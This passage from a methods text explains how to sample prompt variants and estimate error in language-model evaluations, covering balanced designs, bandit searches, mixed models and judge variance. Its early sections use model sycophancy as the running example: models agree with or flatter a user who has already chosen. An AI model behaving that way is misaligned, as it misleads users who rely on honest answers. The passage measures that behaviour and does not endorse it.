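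Even a parser that reads every reply can group different answers together. In an audit of Parikh's longer replies, 24 of the 47 that began with "no" were refusals or meant "it depends". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only about how often models agree, and treats a lower rate as a sign of either disagreement or refusal.

### Sets that are too narrow or too broad

A set of prompts can follow Messing's rule and still be too narrow to represent the prompts people use in practice. Messing had a language model rephrase one instruction and regards the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as lower bounds, because prompts written independently by different researchers would probably vary more.

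Scores barely vary within a narrow set of prompts, and the problem appears only when somebody tries a prompt from outside it. In Parikh's test, models that resisted the ending "right?" also resisted "correct?", and the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across models. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A researcher who used only endings like "right?" might have wrongly concluded that the resistant models stand up to a user who has already chosen. Similarly, in Seo and colleagues' results, accuracy varied by at most 2 points with the user's claimed expertise, authority or social pressure, so a study of those framings alone would have missed the large effect of a shared opinion.

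Researchers can check whether their prompt set is too narrow by separately testing a few prompts from another source, such as real users' messages or another group's paper. If the new prompts pose the same task but their scores fall well outside the main set's range, the main set is too narrow to support a claim about general use.

The opposite error is to mix different questions. Sycophancy includes both gushing praise and giving way on matters of fact, and these don't always rise together. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a language model rate 175 replies at seven levels of sycophancy. Overt flattery rose steeply with the level, but conformity to the user's beliefs peaked at the fifth level, at 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 4, and fell to 0.96 at the top two. A test that averages prompts inviting praise with prompts inviting agreement on facts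 could give the same score to two models that behave quite differently.

A prompt set may be too broad if its prompts fall into groups with a recognisable difference in meaning, and models rank similarly within a group but not between groups. This pattern is stronger evidence than large variation between prompts, which may only show that a model is sensitive to trivial changes. Parikh's "right?" and "correct?" behave like one group. The effect of a stated decision has a correlation of only 0.29 with that of "right?", and the two average effects, 24 and −7.1, have opposite signs. Their mean of about 8 points would suggest mild sycophancy, which describes neither effect. The researcher should split such a set and make the difference in meaning a factor. An average over ordinary use may still include both groups, since people write both kinds of message, but each group should be weighted by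 how often people write it, not by how many examples the researcher thought of.

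## Drawing prompt variants and assigning trials to them

A researcher who knows which facets to vary still has to write the prompts and decide which trials use which of them. Suppose the question is whether a model approves of a plan more readily when the user has already made up their mind. In one condition the user is considering the plan, in the other the user has settled on it, and the model has to answer "wise" or "unwise". The work goes in this order:

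1. Define the admissible variants by writing down what may change and what must stay the same.
2. Generate more candidates than the experiment needs.
3. Check that each candidate poses the same task in both conditions.
4. Draw the sample at random, before the model under test has answered any of the prompts.
5. Assign items, conditions and repeats to the variants.
6. Publish the full list, including the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them.

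The researcher draws the variants before seeing any results, because dropping some afterwards can bias the estimated effect and make the model look too stable. If 20 variants have effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, leaving out the five lowest would raise the average to about 4 points. If the researcher later finds a real fault in a variant, such as a missing word, they can report the result with and without it.

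### Formats from a grammar

Sclar and colleagues define the allowed formats with a grammar, a set of rules for building a prompt from parts. The basic part is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields and number the options in a list. Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors.

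Further restrictions keep the formats natural. If the fields share a line, their separators can't contain a line break. Two separators that match in the original format have to change together. When the options change from letters to Roman numerals, the program also updates any mention of them in the instruction. A home-made script can easily miss this and leave "A or B" in the instruction when the options are I and II.

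A grammar produces hundreds of prompt formats with little effort, and because the words stay the same, nobody has to check each format for a change of meaning. But the formats don't cover differences in wording. The grammar also gives every combination the same probability, although people use some far more than others.

A small sample of prompt variants should concentrate on the features that affect accuracy most. Sclar and colleagues ran 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B and grouped the scores by one feature at a time. In 43 per cent of tasks, at least two separators gave clearly different accuracies (the middle halves of their scores did not overlap). Numbering style made a clear difference in 45 per cent of tasks, and capitalisation in only 3 per cent. For a similar model, adding a third separator is probably more useful than adding a version in capitals.

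### Wordings from models and from people

Researchers often use a language model to generate new wordings. *State of What Art?* used three methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first asked the model to rephrase an existing instruction. The second asked it to describe the task and then write instructions from that description. The third did the same in three separate calls, with worked examples added. An annotator then read all of the roughly 5,000 results and judged about 90 per cent valid for a set of simple language tasks and 84 per cent for a set of harder ones. The second method gave the highest share of valid instructions on the simple tasks (96 per cent) but the lowest on the harder ones (81 per cent).

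Removing the invalid paraphrases barely changed the models' rankings, and the paper concludes that researchers may not need to check paraphrases by hand. That is reasonable for ranking models with around 200 paraphrases per task. But at these rates, about three in a sample of 20 would be invalid, and one that garbles the prompt for only one condition would distort the effect under study. Reading 20 prompts takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to skip the check. A second reader also helps, because validity is partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators disagreed on about 8 per cent of the instructions for the harder tasks.

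Valid paraphrases can be near copies of one another. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives examples of close and distant paraphrases. "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish" have the same grammar and differ in two words, while "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words. Thirty sentences that differed only as the first pair does would look like a large sample but test little more than the choice of synonyms.

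To avoid near copies, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of a prompt for a judge model, then deleted those that were too similar until 100 remained. Valid paraphrases ought to be close in meaning, so shared words and sentence structure are a better basis for deletion than similarity of meaning. Deleting similar versions overrepresents unusual phrasings in the sample, which matters for claims about ordinary use.

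Near copies of a prompt can produce very different scores. In *State of What Art?*, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised the score of Flan-T5-XL by 46 points on average and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28. Even so, a sample full of near copies covers only a small part of the admissible set.

People can write the wordings instead. *State of What Art?* also used 7 to 12 human-written instructions per task. Other researchers wrote these after the models were trained, so the instructions could not have been in the training data. The models' rankings again depended on the instruction. Members of one research group may phrase things alike, so it helps to ask several people outside the group and not to show them one another's versions.

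The source of the prompts can affect the result. *SelfPrompt* (2024) compared prompts built from templates with prompts written by a language model. On one dataset, the robustness score of a small model, Phi-3-mini, fell from 0.648 with templates to 0.619 with model-written prompts, while the larger Phi-3-small's score hardly changed (0.695 and 0.694). The gap between the two models therefore depended slightly on the source of the prompts. A researcher could check for this effect by taking some wordings from people and some from a model.

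### Shuffled orders and real messages

A program can shuffle the answer options or the worked examples without anyone writing new prompts. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. The program should choose an order separately for each item. Otherwise the correct answer may come first throughout the test, as it does under one of the orders used by Habba and colleagues. Shuffling addresses only a model's bias toward certain positions. Sclar and colleagues kept the choice and order of worked examples fixed within each task to isolate the effect of format, so their results don't cover changes in either.

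Messages from real users are the best evidence of how people phrase a request and how often they use each phrasing. But two people seldom ask exactly the same thing, and their messages contain names and private details, so the researcher has to reduce them to templates. The messages also leave out people who gave up on the product and phrasings that its users have learned to avoid. A sensible compromise is to take the wordings from real messages and use a program to add the formats and option orders.

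Maia Polo and colleagues, whose statistical method appears below, leave open how to choose the set of prompts, and no later calculation can make up for a poor choice.

### Twenty variants out of forty

Suppose the researcher now has five wordings, four formats and two orders for the answers "wise" and "unwise", which make 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations. If a program drew 20 of them at random, any given wording would appear at most twice or at least six times in nearly one draw out of four. A balanced draw instead uses each wording four times, each format five times and each answer order ten times. To get this balance, the researcher can pair every wording with every format once and then assign each order to half of the pairs. The table shows which answer comes first in each of the 20 variants.

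| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Format D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | wise | wise | unwise | unwise |
| Wording 2 | unwise | unwise | wise | wise |
| Wording 3 | wise | unwise | wise | unwise |
| Wording 4 | unwise | wise | unwise | wise |
| Wording 5 | wise | unwise | unwise | wise |

A program randomly selects which actual wording becomes Wording 1, which format becomes Format A, and whether to swap "wise" and "unwise" throughout the table. The researcher saves the random seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the draw. Each variant gets 50 trials per condition, one for each of 50 plans. With 20 variants and 2 conditions, the experiment takes 20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 calls to the model.

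Running all 40 combinations with 25 trials per condition would also take 2,000 calls, and would include the 20 combinations that the draw leaves out. With only half of the combinations, the data can't fully separate the effect of answer order from joint effects of wording and format. Drawing 20 makes more sense when somebody has to check every finished prompt, or when the researcher wants a usable estimate for each variant. Either way, the experiment contains only five wordings. If wording is likely to matter most, it is better to write 20 different ones and give each a single format and order, which keeps the number of calls and the balance of formats and orders the same.

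Both conditions should use the same variants, so that a main effect of wording cancels out when they are compared. Suppose instead that ten variants were used for the undecided user and ten others for the decided user, and that the variants' usual approval rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points even if the user's decision had no effect. Sharing variants also lets the researcher see whether the effect of the user's decision is larger under some variants than others, which is impossible if each variant appears in only one condition.

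Conditions can share templates most easily if each template has a slot for the sentence that states the condition. Someone should read both completed versions of each template, because "I've already decided" may fit one wording but contradict another that ends by asking what the user should do. The plans and the order of the answers should also match across conditions.

### Spreading the trials

The 2,000 calls could go to many variants or to a few. Each layout below has two conditions.

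| Layout | Variants | Items per variant | Runs per item and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant with every item | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| A new variant for each item | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A few variants, many repeats | 4 | 5 | 50 |

Running every variant with every item simplifies the analysis because the variants can be compared on the same items. It becomes expensive when researchers also want every combination of facet values. Habba and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time to build their dataset with five fairly small models. They estimate that this much processor time would cost more than $25,000 on a commercial service.

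An experiment can test many more variants if the variant changes throughout. Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, used this design with people and called it a metastudy. They repeated an experiment in which participants clicked on the centre of a target after a letter cued them to favour speed or accuracy. In some trials, other symbols masked the letter. An earlier study had reported that the letter influenced people even when it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously.

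Six laboratories tested 346 people, each in 14 blocks of trials. At the start of every block, the software drew new values for the timing, colours, contrast and mask symbols. Each block included both instructions, with and without masking, so it was a small but complete experiment. None of these "microexperiments" was conclusive alone, but a statistical model combined the results of all 4,844.

The masked letter shifted people's clicks by 3.36 millimetres on average, but the standard deviation of this effect across the microexperiments was 6.46. Colours and mask symbols made little difference to the effect, but how long the letter was on the screen mattered a great deal. The effect appeared only in settings where people could name the letter at least 68 per cent of the time. Baribault and colleagues therefore found no evidence that a letter influences people who can't see it. With one fixed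 duration, they could have found an effect or missed it, but they could not have located this boundary.

They argue that adding variations is more useful than adding data points for testing whether an effect persists across procedures. They also warn that the conclusion covers only the settings drawn, and that a team will rarely think of every facet that matters.

Baribault and colleagues changed the settings once per block, but a language model needs no time to adjust, so an experimenter can draw a new variant for each item and use it in both conditions. *State of What Art?* did something similar for four OpenAI models because testing every paraphrase would have cost too much. It picked a random paraphrase for each item, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times to estimate average performance. A researcher can learn almost nothing about any one variant from a single pair of answers,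 but if the facets are recorded, the researcher can still compare, for example, all the trials with a colon and all those without.

The opposite layout, with many repeats of a few prompts, suits questions about random variation in a model's replies. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times under the same conditions and records how often the model completes the task, gets the right answer and writes code that runs. A company with one settled prompt may need this layout, especially if it worries about rare failures. With four variants, though, the layout is a poor basis for a claim about prompts in general.

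A pilot can help decide how many repeats are enough. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how often AI search engines mention particular brands, collected ten runs for each of 128 combinations of engine, prompt and advertising campaign. It then drew 2,000 random subsets of each size from one to nine runs and compared their results. Researchers can do the same with subsets of variants. However, a subset of nine out of ten runs is bound to resemble all ten, so this method can make a pilot look large enough when it isn't.

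In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) sample rewordings that keep the meaning and estimate how many they need for a meaningful result. A fixed number, such as 20 prompts, won't suit every model, because models that are more sensitive to wording need more.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues' search algorithm, FormatSpread, treats the choice of format as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over accuracy, and this distribution narrows as answers come in. If the distribution starts out uniform, for example, 15 right answers out of 20 would give a Beta distribution with parameters 16 and 6, whose mean is 0.73.

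The program chooses formats by Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws one random value from every format's distribution and picks the format with the highest value. It runs that format on a small batch of new items (20 in the main test) and updates the distribution with the number of right and wrong answers. Formats with good records are picked often, but those with few trials are sometimes picked too, because their wide distributions can yield high values. After half the budget, the program switches to searching for the lowest accuracy, keeping the distributions it has already updated.

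With 320 formats and 51,200 calls, about a sixth of the number needed to test every format on 1,000 items, the estimated accuracy range was within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the calls equally among the formats gave an error of 4 points. Another bandit method, which always picks the format with the highest plausible accuracy, gave an error of 11 points, so an adaptive search isn't always better than an equal split.

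FormatSpread suits claims about a model's best or worst behaviour. It makes most of its calls near the extremes, so the plain average of those calls does not estimate typical performance. It also searches for high and low scores, and the formats that produce them may not be the ones that produce the largest and smallest effects. A researcher interested in the effect of the user's decision would have to search for the formats where the difference between the conditions is largest and smallest.

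### Estimating the whole distribution

PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the score of every prompt in a set from a small fraction of the possible calls. It treats the scores as a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each item, fills in a few cells by calling the model, and predicts the rest.

The procedure first chooses which prompt-item cells to run. At each step it takes one of the prompts with the fewest calls so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items not yet paired with that prompt. With 40 prompts, 100 items and 400 calls, each prompt is paired with 10 items and each item with about 4 prompts. Purely random choices would leave some prompts with hardly any data.

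The program then fits a model borrowed from educational testing. Each prompt *i* has a value θ for how much it helps, and each item *j* has a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

The probability is 50 per cent if θ equals β and 73 per cent if θ exceeds β by 1. A prompt that happened to be assigned easy items therefore gets less credit for its right answers. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, such as colons and line breaks, so that results for one prompt can inform the estimates for similar prompts.

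A prompt's estimated score combines its results on the items tested with predictions for the rest. Suppose a prompt produced correct answers on 12 of 20 items, and the predictions average 55 per cent for the other 980. The estimate is (12 + 539) / 1,000, or 55.1 per cent. The raw score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points, so most of the difference between 60 and 55 could be luck. The program then sorts the estimates for all the prompts, and the median describes typical performance. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a user with no such skill might get.

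They tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had the complete tables. The versions that used features of the text could usually estimate the median accurately from 200 calls, around 1 per cent of the total, but needed more calls to estimate the extremes. They also applied PromptEval to the 100 judge prompts described above, using 1,600 of 80,500 possible calls. The judge's ranking of four similar models changed under 36 per cent of the prompts.

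The statistical model assumes that a helpful prompt helps equally with every item, on the formula's scale. If a prompt improves some answers and worsens others, the predictions for single items will be wrong, though the average may still be close. For an experiment with two conditions, the researcher should estimate each prompt's score in both conditions, subtract one score from the other, and take the median of these differences, which generally isn't equal to the difference between the two conditions' medians.

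### Adaptive methods since 2025, and the lucky winner

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. When the total number of calls is small, some prompts may not have been run, and their contribution then comes entirely from the analyst's starting assumptions. On three of four benchmarks, the method tried every prompt within twice as many calls as there were prompts. On the fourth, a test of resistance to harmful requests, it needed four times as many. An experimenter can avoid the problem by running every variant once in each condition before letting the program choose.

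Much of the other recent work looks for a single good prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) adjusts the number of items in each comparison to how noisy the task is, since larger comparisons leave fewer rounds of search under a fixed cap. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) looks for prompts that do well on several measures at once. In one summarization test with 30 prompts, its better method beat an equal division of calls by about 4 per cent on the smallest budget and 2 per cent on the largest. Gains this small may not justify a more complicated analysis.

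Searching for a single best prompt is useful to a developer, but researchers are wrong to report that prompt's score as typical. On a rhyming task in *State of What Art?*, the models Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b each scored 0.74 with their best instruction, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 respectively over all the instructions.

The highest-scoring prompt may not be the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeated prompt comparisons with different random seeds. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that came first most often typically did so in no more than 60 per cent of the comparisons. For limited data, Habba and colleagues chose the best separator, the best numbering and so on separately, averaging over everything else. This worked better than taking the highest-scoring prompt, which became reliable only after tens of millions of samples.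 Each separator appears in many prompts, so its average is much less noisy than the score of any one combination.

### What to publish

The published list should give the exact text of every variant, its level on each facet, its source, and whether it entered the sample. It should also include the rules for admissible prompts and the random seed, so that others can repeat the draw or add to it. If the researcher fixed the list in advance, a dated copy from before the first run is good evidence of that.

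*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends publishing several outputs for each input and stating how the software picked tokens, since the method can change how models rank. Habba and colleagues release each full response with the settings, the correct answer and the scoring method. Readers can use the full responses to correct the scoring. They can also use the facet labels to reweight the average if they think one wording is far more common than the others.

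## Estimating the effect and its error across protocols

After the model has answered every prompt, the researcher calculates an average effect and an error bar from the answers. The usual calculation treats the trials as the only source of random variation, so it understates the error of a claim about prompts in general.

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark made the same criticism of language research, in which psychologists treated the words they had picked as the only words of interest. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the mistake with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but an analysis that treats the six words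 as fixed supports only the first.

Clark proposed a test that treats both people and words as sources of random variation. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often this and related tests produce false positives. In extreme cases, tests that account for only one of the two sources produced them at least ten times as often as they should. Clark's test avoided this, but it was very conservative when the words differed little, so it could miss real effects.

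Yarkoni extends the criticism to tasks and research sites in *The generalizability crisis*. One of his examples, which *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* recounts, is a replication by Alogna and colleagues (2014). People who had described a perpetrator caught on camera were later worse at recognising that person than people who had done an unrelated task. Yarkoni accepts that the effect was statistically significant but doesn't accept that significance makes it general, because the effect might depend on the stimuli or the testing site.

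### The variance of a difference

Take the experiment with 20 prompt variants, in which a model calls a plan wise or unwise and the user has either settled on the plan or is still considering it. The effect is the difference in approval rates between these two conditions. Each variant has a true difference, which is what the researcher would find with unlimited trials. If both conditions use the same variants, and the variants are independent draws from the admissible set, the variance of the estimated average effect is

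Var = s²/V + e²/T.

Here s² is the variance of the true difference across variants, V is the number of variants, e² is the trial variance of the difference, and T is the number of trials per condition. The standard error is the square root of Var.

A yes-or-no answer with probability p of being yes has variance p(1 − p). If both approval rates are near 30 per cent, each condition contributes about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so e² is about 0.42, or 4,200 in squared percentage points. Suppose the true difference has a standard deviation of 6 points across variants, so s² is 36.

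| Design | s²/V | e²/T | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants ignored, 1,000 trials per condition | – | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 variant, 1,000 trials | 36 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 variant, 10,000 trials | 36 | 0.42 | 6.0 |
| 20 independent variants, 1,000 trials | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 variants made from 5 wordings, 1,000 trials | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

A researcher who used one variant and ignored the first term would report a standard error of 2.0 points when the real one is 6.3. Running ten times as many trials on that variant would reduce the real error only to 6.0, but spreading the original 1,000 trials over 20 variants would reduce it to 2.4.

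The last row applies if all the variation comes from the wording and none from the format or the order of the answers. In that case the 20 variants count as only five independent variants, because they use only five wordings, and the standard error is 3.4.

These errors lead to false findings. Suppose the average effect over all admissible variants is zero and the variants' true effects are normally distributed. With one variant, the usual test at the 5 per cent level would give a significant result 53 per cent of the time with 1,000 trials per condition and 83 per cent of the time with 10,000. The rate rises because the confidence interval shrinks around that variant's effect.

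The formula leaves out variation in the effect across plans. Every variant uses the same 50 plans, and the user's decision may matter more for some plans than for others. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across plans, this adds about 100/50 = 2 to the variance and raises the standard error of the 20-variant design from 2.4 to about 2.8. Using more plans would reduce this added variance, but using more variants would not.

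### From the answers to the estimates

In a balanced experiment, the simplest valid analysis calculates the difference between conditions for each variant, then treats the 20 differences as the observations. Their average is the estimated effect, and their standard deviation divided by √20 is its standard error. In the example, each variant has 50 trials per condition, so trial noise alone gives each difference a variance of 4,200/50 = 84. Adding the 36 for real variation between variants gives 120, or a standard deviation of 10.95 points. Dividing by √20 gives 2.4 points, the same as the formula.

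The researcher can estimate s by reversing the same arithmetic. The observed variance is 120, and subtracting the 84 that trial noise would produce leaves 36.

If the variation might come mostly from the wordings, the researcher should average within each wording first and analyse the five averages. For unbalanced data, or several random factors at once, a mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects, does this work. For this experiment the model is

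answer = average + condition + plan + variant + (condition × plan) + (condition × variant) + noise.

The variance of the condition-by-variant term corresponds to s². Some analysts include only the variant term, which lets overall approval vary by prompt but assumes that the user's decision has the same effect under every prompt. They can truthfully report that prompts were a random effect, but their error bar omits the variation in the decision's effect across prompts. In the R package lme4, the variant-only model uses `(1 | variant)`, and the model with both terms uses `(1 + condition | variant)`.

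*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, lists some practical advantages of mixed models. Analysts can use the original observations instead of averages, and missing data cause fewer problems. According to the tutorial, the main advantage is that conclusions can extend to new stimuli as well as new participants.

For right-or-wrong answers, NIST demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got estimates of generalised accuracy that were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which analysts can check.

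NIST also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, though neither measures the effect of wording. The models it compared averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid. Repeated answers varied more on the logic problems, while performance varied more between questions on the table problems. Repeated runs would therefore reduce error more for the logic problems, and new questions would reduce it more for the table problems.

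Such models usually measure effects in log-odds, and an effect that is constant in log-odds is not constant in percentage points. A log-odds shift of 0.5 raises a rate of 10 per cent by 5.5 points and a rate of 50 per cent by 12. If variants have very different approval rates, s may be large on one scale and small on the other, so the researcher should state which scale is used.

### Projecting the error of another design

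Once researchers have estimated the variance components from a pilot, they can predict the error of designs that nobody has run. Generalisability theory calls this a design study, or D-study. Researchers divide each component by the number of levels the design averages over. For an average score, they divide item variance by the number of items, prompt variance by the number of prompts, and the variance of the item-prompt interaction by the product of the two.

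In the example, the trial term and the variant term are equal at about nine variants. Below that number, extra variants help more than extra trials. With five independent variants, doubling the trials lowers the standard error from 3.4 to 3.0, while doubling the variants lowers it to 2.8. With 20 variants, doubling the trials lowers it from 2.4 to 2.0, while doubling the variants lowers it only to 2.3.

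Messing applies this method to language-model evaluations under the name total evaluation error. Besides items, prompt variants and models, his statistical model includes temperature and the interactions between pairs of factors. In simulations under his standard assumptions, the design study always identified the change that would improve precision most. When he applied the method to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones.

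The table gives the main sources of variance in the average score on two benchmarks. AILuminate tests whether models' replies are safe, and three judge models rated 141 of them. MMLU is a set of exam questions with an answer key, so it needs no judge.

| Source of variance | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (AILuminate) or tested model (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
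| Item × judge, or item × tested model | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt on its own | under 0.5% | 2.7%, including interactions |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | – |

On AILuminate, the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The judges agreed that most replies were safe and disagreed about a few borderline ones. Messing repeated the analysis, leaving out one judge at a time, and the terms involving judges still made up 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent but take nine times as many judgments. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent and take 120 times as many.

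Wording did matter on AILuminate, despite the "under 0.5%" figure. The 12.4% for prompt and judge together means that rewording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. They don't cancel out for someone who uses a single judge.

The MMLU result is stronger evidence that prompts can have little effect, since average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompts. But the 2.7 per cent share is for a design that averages over those four prompts. With one prompt, the terms involving prompts would be four times as large and make up about 10 per cent of the total.

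The prompts' share also depends on which prompts count as variants. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it changed the answer format, which follows his rule for equivalent variants. That prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent. The small share therefore applies only if researchers have already removed such faults.

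Questions account for the largest share of variance in the MMLU figures partly because those figures describe an average score. When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions cancels out. A researcher comparing models or conditions therefore needs the interaction terms, and can't use the variance shares for an average score to determine how many prompts are required.

Messing also used MMLU to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the design study. Asking as many questions as possible with one prompt worked well until all 200 questions had been used, and then the error stopped falling. Following the design study meant adding prompts at that point, and with the largest numbers of calls this gave an error about half as large as using one prompt. So even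 a source with a share of 2.7 per cent can limit precision once the researcher has dealt with the larger ones.

The case for varying the prompt was clearer in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Messing had three judges score 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time, and larger samples made this worse. Averaging over all judges and prompts also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when judges rated replies on a five-point scale, but by only 1.3 points when they picked the better reply.

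Averaging also makes it harder to inflate a score by trying many versions of a model and publishing the best. Messing estimates from the same comparisons that a developer who tried 27 versions would gain 56 points on Arena's Elo scale with one judge and one prompt, but 32 with three judges and five prompts. Varying only the judges or only the prompts reduced the estimated gain to 46.

For AI agents, the harness can be the largest source of variation left out of the reported error. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, gives intervals that cover only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models that are adjacent in the ranking. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses and found that the interaction of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Once the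 error included this interaction and the choice of tasks, the data no longer separated any of the pairs. A company that has settled on one harness needn't include the variation due to harnesses.

Prompts also mattered little in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which compared 16 models' ratings of school mathematics lesson transcripts with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the variance in the mismatch, and the researchers suggest that the models share errors from similar training data. However, measures of pupils' learning are noisy, and every model and prompt is compared with the same measure for a given lesson. Noise in that measure therefore counts as variation between lessons, which reduces the share attributed to models and prompts.

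### A limit that more items cannot raise

In the September preprint *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asks how many items and judges a benchmark needs to tell two systems apart. The study draws on 350,000 judgments in which nine judge models scored systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of items. Most sets had 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each.

The crucial component is the interaction between system and judge, which arises when a judge favours some systems more than other judges do. If only one judge is used, the reliability of the scores can't exceed

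system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance),

however many items the benchmark has. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in the systems' average scores reflected real differences between them, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.600. With 30 items, Anand estimates that reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges.

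That estimate depends heavily on which judges the researcher considers. The nine included one that Anand chose for being weak and an older model. With only the six current judges, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. The other three sets of items then had limits above 0.8, so one judge could be enough for them.

Anand also calculates the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect. With 30 items, one judge and one run, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four sets. The median improvement claimed in the published papers he examined was 0.28 points. He calculated the detectable differences using the nine-judge panel, so a panel of current judges could probably detect somewhat smaller ones.

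Improving the scoring protocol can help more than adding judges. On the same material, a generic rubric required 18 judges, while MT-Bench's own template, with a 10-point scale and reference answers, required 3. Asking judges to choose between two replies raised the limit for one judge to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second, so researchers have to run both orders.

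The limit has the same form as the formula for prompts, where s²/V stays at 36 with one variant, no matter how many trials the researcher runs. But Anand's figures don't measure that prompt term, because each combination of model and prompt configuration counts as a separate system. A difference caused by a prompt is therefore part of what the benchmark is meant to detect.

His experiment also showed that stored responses can hide trial noise. At first, the service that passed requests to the models was saving responses, so 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls returned a copy of the first reply and the judges looked perfectly consistent. Anyone estimating e² from repeated calls should check that each reply has its own response identifier.

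### Correcting a result from one laboratory

Animal researchers reached the same statistical model after several laboratories had produced conflicting results. Kafkafi, Benjamini and colleagues (2005), in *Genotype–environment interactions in mouse behavior*, proposed treating the laboratory, and its interaction with genotype, as random effects. A difference between two strains then counts as established only if it is large compared with how much such differences vary between laboratories.

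A single laboratory can't estimate that variation from its own mice, but it can borrow an estimate. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* (2023) tests a way of doing so. The researchers take the standard deviation of the genotype-by-laboratory interaction from earlier studies and divide it by the standard deviation among mice of the same group. This ratio, γ, has no units, so it can be applied in a laboratory that measures distance in inches instead of centimetres. With n₁ and n₂ mice in the two groups and a standard deviation of σ within groups, the variance of the difference becomes

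σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 2γ²).

The factor of 2 is there because each genotype has its own interaction with the laboratory. Here 2γ²σ² corresponds to s² in the earlier formula, and V is 1.

For the body weight of female mice, the standard deviation was about 0.8 grams for the interaction and 1.4 grams among mice within a group, so γ, the ratio of the two, was 0.57. With ten mice per strain, the usual standard error of a difference between strains is 0.63 grams and the corrected one is 1.29 grams. A difference of 2 grams would be significant by the usual test but not by the corrected one. Even with unlimited mice, the corrected error would stay above 1.1 grams. For distance travelled in an open field, γ was close to 1 or higher, so results from one laboratory are even less reliable.

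To test the correction, the researchers took 152 comparisons from five published studies and repeated them in three laboratories, one at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States and two at Tel Aviv University. They called a result replicable if it was significant across the three laboratories with laboratory treated as a random effect. By this standard, 53 results were replicable and 99 were not. The table shows how many results in each group would have been significant in the original data under three rules.

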